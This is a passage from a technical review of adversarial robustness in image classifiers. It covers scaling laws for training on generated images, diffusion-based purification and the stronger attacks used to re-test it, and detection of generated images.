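Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much network size, the number of images and image quality each contribute. They varied quality by using three generators and running one of them, EDM, with different numbers of denoising steps. With fewer steps, each step must remove more noise, and the images are worse. EDM gave an FID of 35.54 with five denoising steps, 14.26 with six, 6.79 with seven, 2.48 with ten and 1.82 with 20. PFGM++, a related method based on equations from electrostatics, gave 1.76, and a diffusion model steered by a discriminator gave 1.65. The researchers then trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million images, showing each image about once.

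They fitted the following formula to the loss on attacked test images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. Here α, β and ε are fitted constants, unrelated to the step size, the TRADES setting and the noise above. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that remains however large both become. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Because ε is positive and ζ negative, a higher FID (poorer images) shrinks the part of the loss that more images can remove and raises the part that remains however many are added.

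Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are

$$\frac{6.69}{366{,}000{,}000^{0.24}} \approx 0.059, \qquad \frac{9.89 \times 2.65^{-0.28}}{500{,}000{,}000^{0.23}} \approx 0.075, \qquad 0.48 \times 2.65^{0.16} \approx 0.561$$

The predicted loss is their sum, 0.695. Bartoldson and colleagues convert losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their training runs:

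$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times L$$

This gives a predicted accuracy of 73.7%. The network's measured AutoAttack accuracy was 73.71%, compared with 71.07% for the previous leader. The close match is partly luck, because the line predicts accuracy under a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and scores on that attack tend to be about a point higher. The actual run also used only 300 million different generated images and mixed in one CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven of them. Even so, an error of about a point is small for a network larger than any used in the fit and trained on five times as many images.

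The same formula predicts that doubling the number of images would add about 0.8 points and doubling the number of weights about 0.7, while using images with an FID of 6.79 would subtract more than six. These estimates come from one family of networks and one small dataset, and the formula fits poorly when the worst images, with an FID of 35.54, are included. Bartoldson and colleagues built a more complicated formula for that case and reached similar conclusions.

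They also found that earlier work had used networks that were too large for their training sets. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computation as Wang and colleagues' 267-million-weight network, scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. With good images, extra computation should go toward enlarging the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With the five-step images, more of it should go into the network, because additional bad images help little.

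### The ceiling near 90%

When the network and the dataset become very large, only the third term is left. For the best generator it is 0.561, which corresponds to 83.7% accuracy. For a perfect generator, with an FID of 0, it is 0.48, or 89.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore predict that this method can't get far beyond 90%. They put human performance at about 90% too, and estimate that even with unlimited perfect images, reaching it would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

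To find out why there should be a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The people labelled about 64% correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

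Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid because they no longer showed their category clearly enough to deserve the label. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. The limit of 8/255 is meant to prevent this, and for most images it does, but an attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the people's accuracy to 96.46%.

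The existence of invalid images is well supported, since anyone can look at them. The close agreement between the two figures of about 90% is weaker evidence. On the straight line above, the best network's accuracy corresponds to a loss of 0.69, so placing the ceiling at 0.48 requires a long extrapolation, and the more complicated formula gives 0.52, or about 87%. The people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so some of their errors come from tiny, unclear photographs. The attack targeted the network rather than the people, and AutoAttack might produce more invalid images against a stronger network, which would lower the ceiling further.

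### Results since 2024

Bartoldson and colleagues' network is still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, whose newest entries date from 2024. All of the top ten use generated images, directly or through a network they build on. MeanSparse, in second place, adds a filtering step to the top network and scores higher under AutoAttack (75.28%), but an attack adapted to the filter lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks entries by their lowest known accuracy, and it accepts results from adaptive attacks because a defence can be tuned to AutoAttack without becoming more robust.

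*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher AutoAttack result that is not on the list. Transformers had done badly on CIFAR-10 because they overfit small datasets. Wu and colleagues trained a large transformer on Wang and colleagues' 50 million generated images, mixed with the CIFAR-10 photographs, and reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% ordinary accuracy. Much of the gain came from training longer, since the same transformer scored 72.17% robust accuracy after a fifth of the training. The network has no added component like MeanSparse's filter, so an adaptive attack would probably lower its score less than MeanSparse's, but RobustBench lists no such test.

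Huang and colleagues get more out of the diffusion model by using its internal features as well as its pictures. Their method, diffusion representation alignment, adds a little noise to a training image, passes it through a frozen diffusion model and records the activity of one of the middle layers, h_diff. The classifier receives the attacked version of the same image and produces its own features, h_cls. A small extra network g translates these so that the two can be compared, and the training loss becomes

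$$L = L_{\text{adversarial}} - \lambda \cos\left(g(h_{\text{cls}}),\, h_{\text{diff}}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training therefore pulls the features of an attacked horse image towards the diffusion model's features of the original image. Developers discard g and the diffusion model after training, so the classifier runs at its normal speed.

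The table shows Huang and colleagues' results, in per cent, for classifiers whose training sets all included generated images. The limit on the attack is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a companion to CIFAR-10 and has 100 categories.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy, aligned | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44 | 93.17 | 67.31 | 67.86 |
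| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 94.35 | 95.13 | 71.31 | 72.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 68.34 | 69.85 | 35.72 | 36.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/2 | 68.53 | 69.95 | 36.52 | 37.43 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 74.40 | 76.30 | 54.34 | 56.42 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 74.67 | 76.86 | 54.88 | 55.53 |

The gains are small but consistent, and alignment raises both clean and robust accuracy, which usually trade off against each other. Generated images still matter more for robust accuracy. On ImageNet, adding 4 million of them raised ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and alignment then added about two points. The diffusion features are not enough on their own. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports 56% under AutoAttack for a classifier built on frozen diffusion features, but Huang and colleagues found that such scores drop substantially once the attack accounts for the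 randomness in the features.

A control experiment suggests that the gain in robustness depends on learning to generate images, not just on training with noisy ones. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images and used its features as the alignment target instead. Robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, which is lower than with no alignment.

They also question whether image quality is the main reason that generated images help. They counted how many independent directions in a classifier's features were needed to recover 99% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. A classifier trained adversarially on photographs needed 14. Adding generated images reduced this to 11, while adding alignment to the training on photographs raised it to 42. Generated images seem to push the classifier towards a few reliable features, perhaps because they are easier to classify than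 photographs. This is consistent with the scaling law, which shows that FID correlates with usefulness among generators of one kind but doesn't explain why.

Adversarially trained classifiers still make more mistakes on ordinary images than conventionally trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with conventional networks of the same or a similar architecture. Those trained to resist changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 were on average 7.6 points less accurate, and the gap on ImageNet was 8.5 points. Training on generated images has reduced this loss of accuracy. Adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 networks classified 85.3% of ordinary images correctly in 2020, when trained on photographs alone, and 93.3% with Wang and colleagues' generated images. But adversarial training protects only against small changes, and Song and colleagues' generator search fooled adversarially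 trained classifiers in more than 80% of attempts.

### Training without an attacker

Generated images can also replace photographs in ordinary training, which would save the cost of collecting and labelling photographs. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, tested four models that other groups had trained on generated images, mostly from Stable Diffusion. Two were ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The other two were SynCLR, which learns without labels by treating several images from one prompt as views of the same thing, and SynCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on generated images and their prompts.

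The table pairs each model with a counterpart trained on photographs and gives accuracy in per cent. The attack is projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of only 1/255, and none of the models had adversarial training. The last column gives the average accuracy over ten computed corruptions, such as noise, motion blur and JPEG compression.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet | Under attack | Under corruptions |
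|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million photographs | 80.1 | 16.7 | 53.0 |
| SynResNet50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million photographs | 76.8 | 20.5 | 53.6 |
| SynViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0 | 5.1 | 25.4 |
| MOCOv3 | 1.2 million photographs | 76.7 | 9.1 | 54.3 |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.5 | 6.2 | 49.9 |
| CLIP | 400 million photographs | 68.3 | 6.3 | 45.6 |
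| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1 | 2.0 | 23.5 |

SynCLR comes closest to its counterpart, MOCOv3, but only SynCLR's features came from generated images. Singh and colleagues trained the last layer of both models on photographs from ImageNet. SynCLR also learned from 500 times as many images as MOCOv3.

On several other measures, the models trained on generated images matched or beat those trained on photographs. SynCLIP relied more on shape and less on texture than any other model tested. SynCLR kept 58% of its accuracy when objects appeared with two uncommon attributes, such as an unusual place and unusual weather, while MOCOv3 kept 45%. Replacing an object's background with one typical of another category lowered SynCLIP's accuracy by 5.3 points and CLIP's by 5.9. On ImageNet, the probabilities that SynCLR and SynCLIP assigned to their answers were about as reliable as those of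 their counterparts, though less so on unusually hard photographs.

These comparisons make weak models look better than they are, because they measure only the drop in accuracy. With the misleading backgrounds, CLIP was still more accurate than SynCLIP, at 77.2% compared with 65.8%.

Singh and colleagues attribute the weakness against corruptions to how clean generated images are. Photographs on the web often contain blur, noise and compression damage, so a classifier trained on them has already been trained on images with these faults. The study's comparison of prompts gives this explanation some support. SynViT-B kept 42% of its accuracy under corruptions when the prompts were category names alone and 54% when they came from CLIP's 80 standard phrases, which include requests for blurry, pixelated and JPEG-damaged photos. Full captions gave the best accuracy on clean images (60%, against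 51% for category names) but hardly improved resistance to corruptions.

### Stylised images against corruptions

If a classifier picks up the wrong textures from generated images, one remedy is to replace the textures. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, did this with style transfer, which repaints a picture in the style of another. An encoder turns the picture and a randomly chosen painting into features c and s, and the method gives the picture's features the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's:

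$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c, s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c - \mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

A decoder then turns the result back into an image. A generated horse keeps its outline but may take on the brushwork and colours of a landscape painting, so texture is no longer a useful clue to the category.

The table shows percentage accuracy on corrupted test images. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories. TrivialAugment applies a random simple change, such as a rotation or colour shift, to each training image.

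| Training | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 48.84 | 24.61 |
| With generated images | 51.96 | 33.74 |
| With style transfer | 62.27 | 34.82 |
| With generated images and style transfer | 63.69 | 39.23 |
| With style transfer and TrivialAugment | 70.10 | 44.41 |
| With all three | 71.56 | 48.00 |

On CIFAR-100, most of the gain comes from style transfer and TrivialAugment, and generated images add only about 1.5 points to the two combined. Generated images help more on TinyImageNet, but the generator used there had learned from the full ImageNet, which has far more photographs, so its images carried information that the classifier's own training set lacked. After longer training and with some further alterations to the CIFAR images, the combined method beat NoisyMix, the previous leader on corrupted CIFAR images, by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10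 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet the lead was almost nine points.

Siedel and colleagues' results also show that FID can be badly misleading. Repainting half of the generated CIFAR-100 images raised their FID from 3.3 to 13.1, yet robustness to corruptions was highest with that share repainted. When they trained on generated TinyImageNet images alone, robustness was highest with every image repainted, at an FID of 39. Such images would have almost no value under Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, but that formula was fitted to unpainted images and a different kind of robustness. FID may therefore be a fair guide for comparing similar generators, but it is a poor one for comparing different kinds of images.

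### Mixing generated images with photographs

Wu and colleagues adversarially trained the same transformer on CIFAR-10 with different shares of generated images. They measured robust accuracy against projected gradient descent attacks with 40 steps.

| Share of generated images | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
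| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Most of the benefit comes from raising the share of generated images from 0% to 50%. Replacing the last photographs hardly matters, and the 0.2-point difference between 90% and 100% could be chance. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise reached 71.7% under AutoAttack with no photographs. The 0% row somewhat overstates the gain because Wu and colleagues did not stop training early, and training too long does the most harm when there are few images.

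Photographs matter much more on ImageNet, where SynViT-B reached only 51% without them. ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10, but the generators also differ. The CIFAR-10 generators had trained on CIFAR-10's own labelled photographs. Stable Diffusion had trained on captioned pictures from the web and was prompted with only a category name, so it could generate the wrong animal, or the right one in a style unlike ImageNet's.

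Adding photographs largely fixed this problem in Singh and colleagues' comparison of CLIP models, which held the total number of training images constant and varied their source. The table shows the results for 371 million images. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy kept under corruptions | Calibration error |
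|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 66% | 52% | 0.14 |
| Generated images | 55% | 31% | 0.16 |
| Both | 66% | 52% | 0.11 |

When trained on both photographs and generated images, the model was as accurate and as robust to corruptions as when trained on photographs alone, and it was better calibrated. Under a simple attack it kept 12% of its accuracy, the same share as with photographs alone, compared with 4% with generated images alone. Generated images could therefore replace some of the photographs without making the model worse on any of these measures.

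Mixing therefore helps most when photographs are scarce for the task, as in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and when the generator was trained on pictures like those the classifier will meet. When photographs are plentiful, the main reason to keep them is that they contain noise and clutter that generated images lack. Leaving them out can make even a classifier that has already learned from photographs worse at recognizing them. ResNet-50 fell to 52% on photographs after fine-tuning on GenSyn10, whereas Dünkel and colleagues' mixture of generated images and photographs lowered accuracy by only two points. The best share of generated images also depends on the other alterations applied to the training images. Siedel and colleagues settled on 50% to 60% with style transfer, but warn that this is probably too high because their generator had trained on some of the photographs they used for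 tuning, which made generated images look more useful than they were.

Developers who gather training images from the web may also end up with an unplanned mixture of photographs and generated images. This raises the risk of model collapse, in which a model trained on generated data loses rare categories or learns a distorted version of the rest. Singh and colleagues' CLIP comparison is mildly reassuring, since accuracy held up as long as the mixture included photographs. But the generated images in that comparison came from prompts written to cover a broad list of concepts, and the images people choose to make and post online could be far less varied.

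Better generators won't necessarily reduce the risk. Adamkiewicz and colleagues' classifier did far worse on photographs when trained on images from Qwen than when trained on images from the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Contamination can also do damage that classification accuracy doesn't measure, such as the growing preference for generated images that Xu and colleagues found in search models. The researchers built the training sets for all of these experiments themselves, so the results show what contamination could do, but not how much of it today's web collections contain or whether it has already changed the encoders trained on them.

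## Diffusion models as a defence when an image arrives

Unlike adversarial training, which changes the classifier before it is used, purification leaves the classifier as it is and cleans each image on arrival. Diffusion models seem well suited to this because they learn to remove noise. Purification with a diffusion model looked more robust than adversarial training in its first tests, but less robust in later, stronger tests.

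### How purification works

Samangouei and colleagues introduced a forerunner of these defences, Defense-GAN, in 2018. It searches a GAN's latent codes for the one that generates the closest match to the incoming image, then passes that match to the classifier. A GAN trained only on clean images should be unable to reproduce an attacker's pattern. But it must also be able to generate a close match for every legitimate image, and *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies limited generative capacity as a common weakness of early methods of this kind.

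DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, is the standard form of diffusion purification. It adds noise to the incoming image up to a chosen step t*, runs the diffusion model's denoising procedure from t* back to zero, and classifies the result. If x is the original image, δ the attacker's perturbation and ε fresh random noise, the noisy image is

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,(x + \delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\varepsilon$$

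Choosing t* involves a trade-off. Suppose an attack has changed a pixel value by 8, and the horse in the picture differs from its background by 100. The sizes below use the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and are converted back to the 0 to 255 scale.

| Noise steps | Typical size of the noise | What remains of the attack's 8 | What remains of the horse's 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 8.0 | 99 |
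| 100 | 41 | 7.6 | 95 |
| 200 | 74 | 6.5 | 81 |
| 300 | 99 | 5.0 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 127 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

After 30 steps, the noise is less than twice the size of the attack's change, so much of the attack can survive. After 200, the noise is more than ten times larger than the attack's change, but the horse's outline is still visible because it extends over many pixels. After 1,000, the horse is no longer visible either, and the diffusion model will produce a different picture. The attack is harder to mask than the table suggests, because its changes to thousands of values all push towards the same wrong label, while the noise at each value is independent.

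*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 30 to 300 noise steps. As the number of steps increased, ordinary accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

### Why the first robustness figures were too high

According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original DiffPure paper reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues had reached 66.10% with adversarial training the year before. But a robustness figure is reliable only if the attack used to measure it is strong, and purification interferes with attacks in two ways that don't make the classifier safer.

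One is randomness. The purifier draws new noise every time, so a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. If the slope for a pixel over five draws is 3, −4, 2, 1 and 3, an attacker who sees only the second draw will push the pixel the wrong way. The average, 1, gives the right direction. Attackers therefore average the gradient over N purifications:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\big(f(P(x, \varepsilon_n)),\, y\big)$$

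Here P is the purifier, ε_n are its random draws, f is the classifier and L is the loss. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and projected gradient descent that uses it is written PGD+EOT.

The other difficulty is the length of the computation. DiffPure may run its network a hundred times per image, and the usual way of computing a gradient stores the intermediate results of every run, which can exceed a graphics card's memory. Kang, Song and Li (2023) add in *DiffAttack* that the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit over so many steps. Early tests therefore used shortcuts. One, called BPDA, computes the gradient as if the purifier returned the image unchanged. This works tolerably for a defence that only blurs the image slightly, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers noticeably alter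 even clean images. DiffPure's test used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient but can be inaccurate in practice.

Lee and Kim used a surrogate purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that they could compute the gradient through all of its steps. They also found that AutoAttack was the weaker test of DiffPure, which scored 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD+EOT.

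### Re-tests since 2023

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) computed exact gradients by storing only the image after each step and recalculating everything else when needed. The paper also found errors in earlier implementations of this method, including rounding that made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, before and after these corrections. GDMP is a version of DiffPure that pulls the image towards the incoming one during denoising. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to guide denoising in this way.

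| Defence | Re-test | Earlier figure | New figure | Main change to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 74.38 | 46.84 | surrogate instead of adjoint gradients |
| GDMP | Lee and Kim | 75.59 | 24.06 | surrogate gradients instead of BPDA |
| DiffPure | Kassis and colleagues | 62.11 | 48.05 | corrected exact gradients |
| GDMP | Kassis and colleagues | 24.53 | 19.53 | corrected exact gradients |
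| MimicDiffusion | Kassis and colleagues | 92.67 | 25.78 | gradients through the guidance; majority vote |

MimicDiffusion's original test left out the gradients through the guidance, although the incoming image could affect the result only through that guidance. For DiffPure, *ADBM* (2024) gives a third estimate, 45.83% with 100 denoising steps. Three groups using different attack programs agree to within about two points, so a figure in the high forties is fairly reliable for a single purification.

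Testing each image with a single purification may overstate robustness. If an attacked image has a 10% chance of fooling the classifier each time, the classifier will usually label it correctly in a single test, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19% when they counted an image as robust only if the classifier labelled all ten purified copies correctly, and 39.45% when they took the majority label of ten copies.

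The stricter count suits a spam filter that lets people resubmit an image as often as they like. A system that blocks an account after a few failures is less vulnerable to repeated attempts. The majority vote is a better defence in either case, although it takes ten times as much computation, because an image with a 10% chance of success would fool most of ten copies less than once in a thousand tries.

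### What purification removes

These results raise doubts about whether purification removes the attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) considers an attacker who knows the random noise in advance, and concludes that purifiers mostly rely on randomness to hide the effective directions of attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often smooth the perturbation. Randomness gives some protection because real attackers don't know the noise in advance, but they can average over many samples of it.

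Lee and Kim found that guiding a purifier's output towards the incoming image can bring the attack back, because that image contains the attack. Without guidance, a version of GDMP had 87.70% ordinary accuracy and 38.44% robust accuracy. Guidance based on structural similarity raised ordinary accuracy to 93.75% but cut robust accuracy to 6.88%. Under BPDA, both versions had appeared to have about 75% robust accuracy.

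Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that survives the added noise better. Most attacks change neighbouring pixels in different directions, whereas theirs makes smooth changes across many pixels. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 3% or less on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with majority voting. The changes were limited by a score on LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two images look, rather than by a norm, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for changes of 8/255.

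### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add far more noise than DiffPure does. In their main CIFAR-10 setting, the noise has a standard deviation of 16 on an image whose values run from −1 to 1, which leaves almost nothing visible. To recover the object, each denoising step mixes the diffusion model's own direction with a pull towards a copy of the incoming image:

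$$d = (1-w)\,d_{\text{model}} + w\,d_{\text{copy}}$$

The method shifts the copy by a small random amount. The weight w shrinks as the noise falls and becomes zero for the last part of the process. Without this cut-off, robust accuracy was close to zero because the pull rebuilt the attack, much as it did in GDMP.

Nguyen and colleagues largely followed Lee and Kim's recommendations, using 512 test images, 20 random draws per gradient and, on CIFAR-10, 200 attack steps. NADD needs at most 38 denoising steps, few enough to compute the full gradient. It reached 59.52% under PGD+EOT, a credible improvement on DiffPure's 46.84%. In their main tests, they did not count repeated submissions or include the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*.

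Their claim of a record on ImageNet is weaker. NADD scored 44.23% with a limit of 4/255, compared with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier. The difference is about the size of the sampling error for 512 images. The results table also labels all its figures as AutoAttack, although Lee and Kim measured theirs with PGD+EOT. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored nearly 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD+EOT, so the choice of attack could easily outweigh a two-point lead. NADD's score is also not a record if one includes adversarially trained networks with newer architectures, since Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B reached 56.42%.

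*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) denoises each image from two noise levels. The noisier version loses more of the attack but also more detail. *TARO* combines the two denoised versions into a target, moves the image a little towards it and repeats. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.27% under PGD+EOT, but that attack took only 20 steps and approximated the gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas used AutoAttack with averaging and computed the gradient through the whole process, robust accuracy fell to 71.09%.

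A second version, which includes a model trained on attackers' perturbations, scored 87.50% in the fuller test. That is more than 12 points above Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained transformer and not far from Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for people. However, Wesego and Rooshenas used only 128 images, so the margin of error is about six points. AutoAttack was also the weaker attack against both DiffPure and NADD. Other purifiers' scores have fallen by a third or more in corrected tests, so this one needs an independent re-test before anyone relies on it.

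Some of a purifier's apparent success may also come from rounding. Attack programs compute with decimals, but an image file usually stores whole numbers. Dai, Wang and colleagues found that converting AutoAttack's ImageNet images to whole numbers alone restored 38% accuracy. A competent attacker would allow for rounding, so tests should use attacks that do the same.

### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model can also do the classifying itself. A diffusion classifier, like the one tested in CNS-Bench, chooses the label under which the model best predicts the noise added to the image:

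$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\|^2\,\right]$$

where ε is the noise added, x_t the noisy image and ε_θ the model's estimate of the noise. If the average error for a picture is 0.020 under "horse" and 0.023 under "deer", the answer is "horse". The method averages over many noise draws because a single one could easily reverse such a small difference.

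*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen et al., 2024) reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, after adjusting each image to make it more probable under the diffusion model. This is slightly above the best adversarially trained networks, but the defence uses random draws and long computation, both of which misled early tests of purification. A related method has a mathematical guarantee that covers more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images against any change with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.5, however the attacker finds it. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, so the guarantee covers much smaller changes than the first test allowed.

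The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. With 100 noise draws per label, a basic diffusion classifier runs its network 1,000 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 100,000 times for an ImageNet image. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of runs with a network that estimates the noise for all labels at once. In CNS-Bench, a diffusion classifier took about 20 minutes per image. It also coped worse with snow and cartoon style than ordinary transformers did.

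### Frozen diffusion features

A method that needs much less computation uses the diffusion model only to extract features. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes added a little noise to each image, ran a diffusion model once and recorded the output of one of its middle layers. They froze the diffusion model's weights and trained only a small classifier on these features. With noise from step 90, one such classifier had 73% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 56% under AutoAttack, without adversarial training.

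There is reason to doubt the AutoAttack score. The same head scored 44% under APGD, an attack of the type that AutoAttack includes, and 39% under ordinary projected gradient descent. AutoAttack should not give a much higher score than one of its components, since it counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. The random noise was probably disrupting the attack.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar head with noise from step 50, and its robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3% when they averaged over the noise. They also fixed the noise so that it could not interfere with the attack. The features then resisted very small perturbations better than an ordinary classifier did, but needed adversarial training to be competitive at the usual perturbation limit.

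Yagoda and colleagues also report robustness in object detectors, but with the same uncertainty about the attacks. One adversarially trained detector scored 57.02 out of 100 on clean images and 57.19 under attack. Since the attack didn't lower the score at all, it probably failed to find the detector's weaknesses.

### Comparison with adversarial training

The fairest comparison uses the same classifier architecture and similar attacks. The table gives results in per cent on CIFAR-10 for WideResNet-28-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack is projected gradient descent, with averaging for the randomised defences.

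| Defence | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 46.84 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, with eight rounds of noise | 90.16 | 55.82 |
| NADD | 90.22 | 59.52 |
| Adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues | 87.51 | 66.01 |

All three purifiers have higher ordinary accuracy than Gowal and colleagues' 2021 network, but Wang and colleagues' 2023 adversarially trained network, with the same architecture, beats them on this measure too, at 92.44%. Lee and Kim combined the two defences by putting a purifier with 100 noise steps in front of a larger network from Gowal and colleagues, and robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%.

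Purification does better against attacks that a network's training did not cover. Wang and colleagues' network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, scores 70.25% against ℓ2 changes of size 0.5. DiffPure scores 79.45% and NADD 85.30% against changes of that size, though under PGD+EOT rather than AutoAttack. The smooth attack from *DiffBreak* showed the limits of this wider protection, and it also reduced a combination of DiffPure and an adversarially trained classifier to 0.78% robust accuracy.

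Adversarial training needs extra computation only while the classifier is being trained, and the finished classifier runs at normal speed. Purification needs no retraining of the classifier, but every image has to pass through the diffusion model. On one H100 graphics card, Nguyen and colleagues measured 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image for NADD, 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's purifier. A service that receives a million images a day would need about 13, 48 and 544 cards respectively, running continuously.

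Purification is therefore most useful when a classifier's owner can't retrain it, the service handles few images, and attackers can't see the model's weights. Lee and Kim's purifier kept 89.38% robust accuracy against Square, an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. But many of the diffusion models used for purification are public, and an attacker who also gets a copy of the classifier can develop attacks on the copies using full gradients.

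## How detectors tell generated images from photographs

A trained classifier can often tell generated images from photographs when people can't. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three standard networks trained on photographs and the output of diffusion models. Accuracy was above 98% in eight of the twelve combinations of network and image source, and never below 86%. When both sets of images came from the same generator, accuracy was 50% to 51%, about the same as guessing, as expected when there is no difference to find.

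Detectors seem to respond more to how a generator is built than to how good its images are. A ResNet-50 distinguished images from two diffusion models with similar FIDs 99.7% of the time, while people did little better than guessing. Its accuracy was only 75% on images from the smallest and largest versions of EDM2, although their FIDs differed (2.91 and 1.81). The evidence is also spread across the image, since a ResNet-50 given only the central 16 by 16 pixels still scored 99.8%.

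A major limit of these results is that You et al. tested each classifier on the same generators that had supplied its training images. Coccomini, Esuli and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Images Generated by Diffusers*, had already tested classifiers on images from other generators. Their ResNet-50 trained on Stable Diffusion images scored 97.1% on Stable Diffusion but 61.4% on GLIDE, an older diffusion model. When trained on GLIDE images, it scored 99.3% on GLIDE and 50.2% on Stable Diffusion.

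Later generators have changed the traces without removing them. Khan and colleagues' detectors still scored above 97% on the late-2025 generators they had been trained on, though resizing may have raised the scores. But newer models such as FLUX use different networks from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and some generators no longer use diffusion. Even a modest change to a generator can make its images harder to detect. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained further to produce more photographic images. With the same prompts, starting noise and settings, most detectors did much worse on the second version.

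### Traces of upsampling

Many generators work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in stages to produce the final image. This upsampling leaves traces in the image's spectrum, which measures how strongly the image varies at each level of detail, from broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies).

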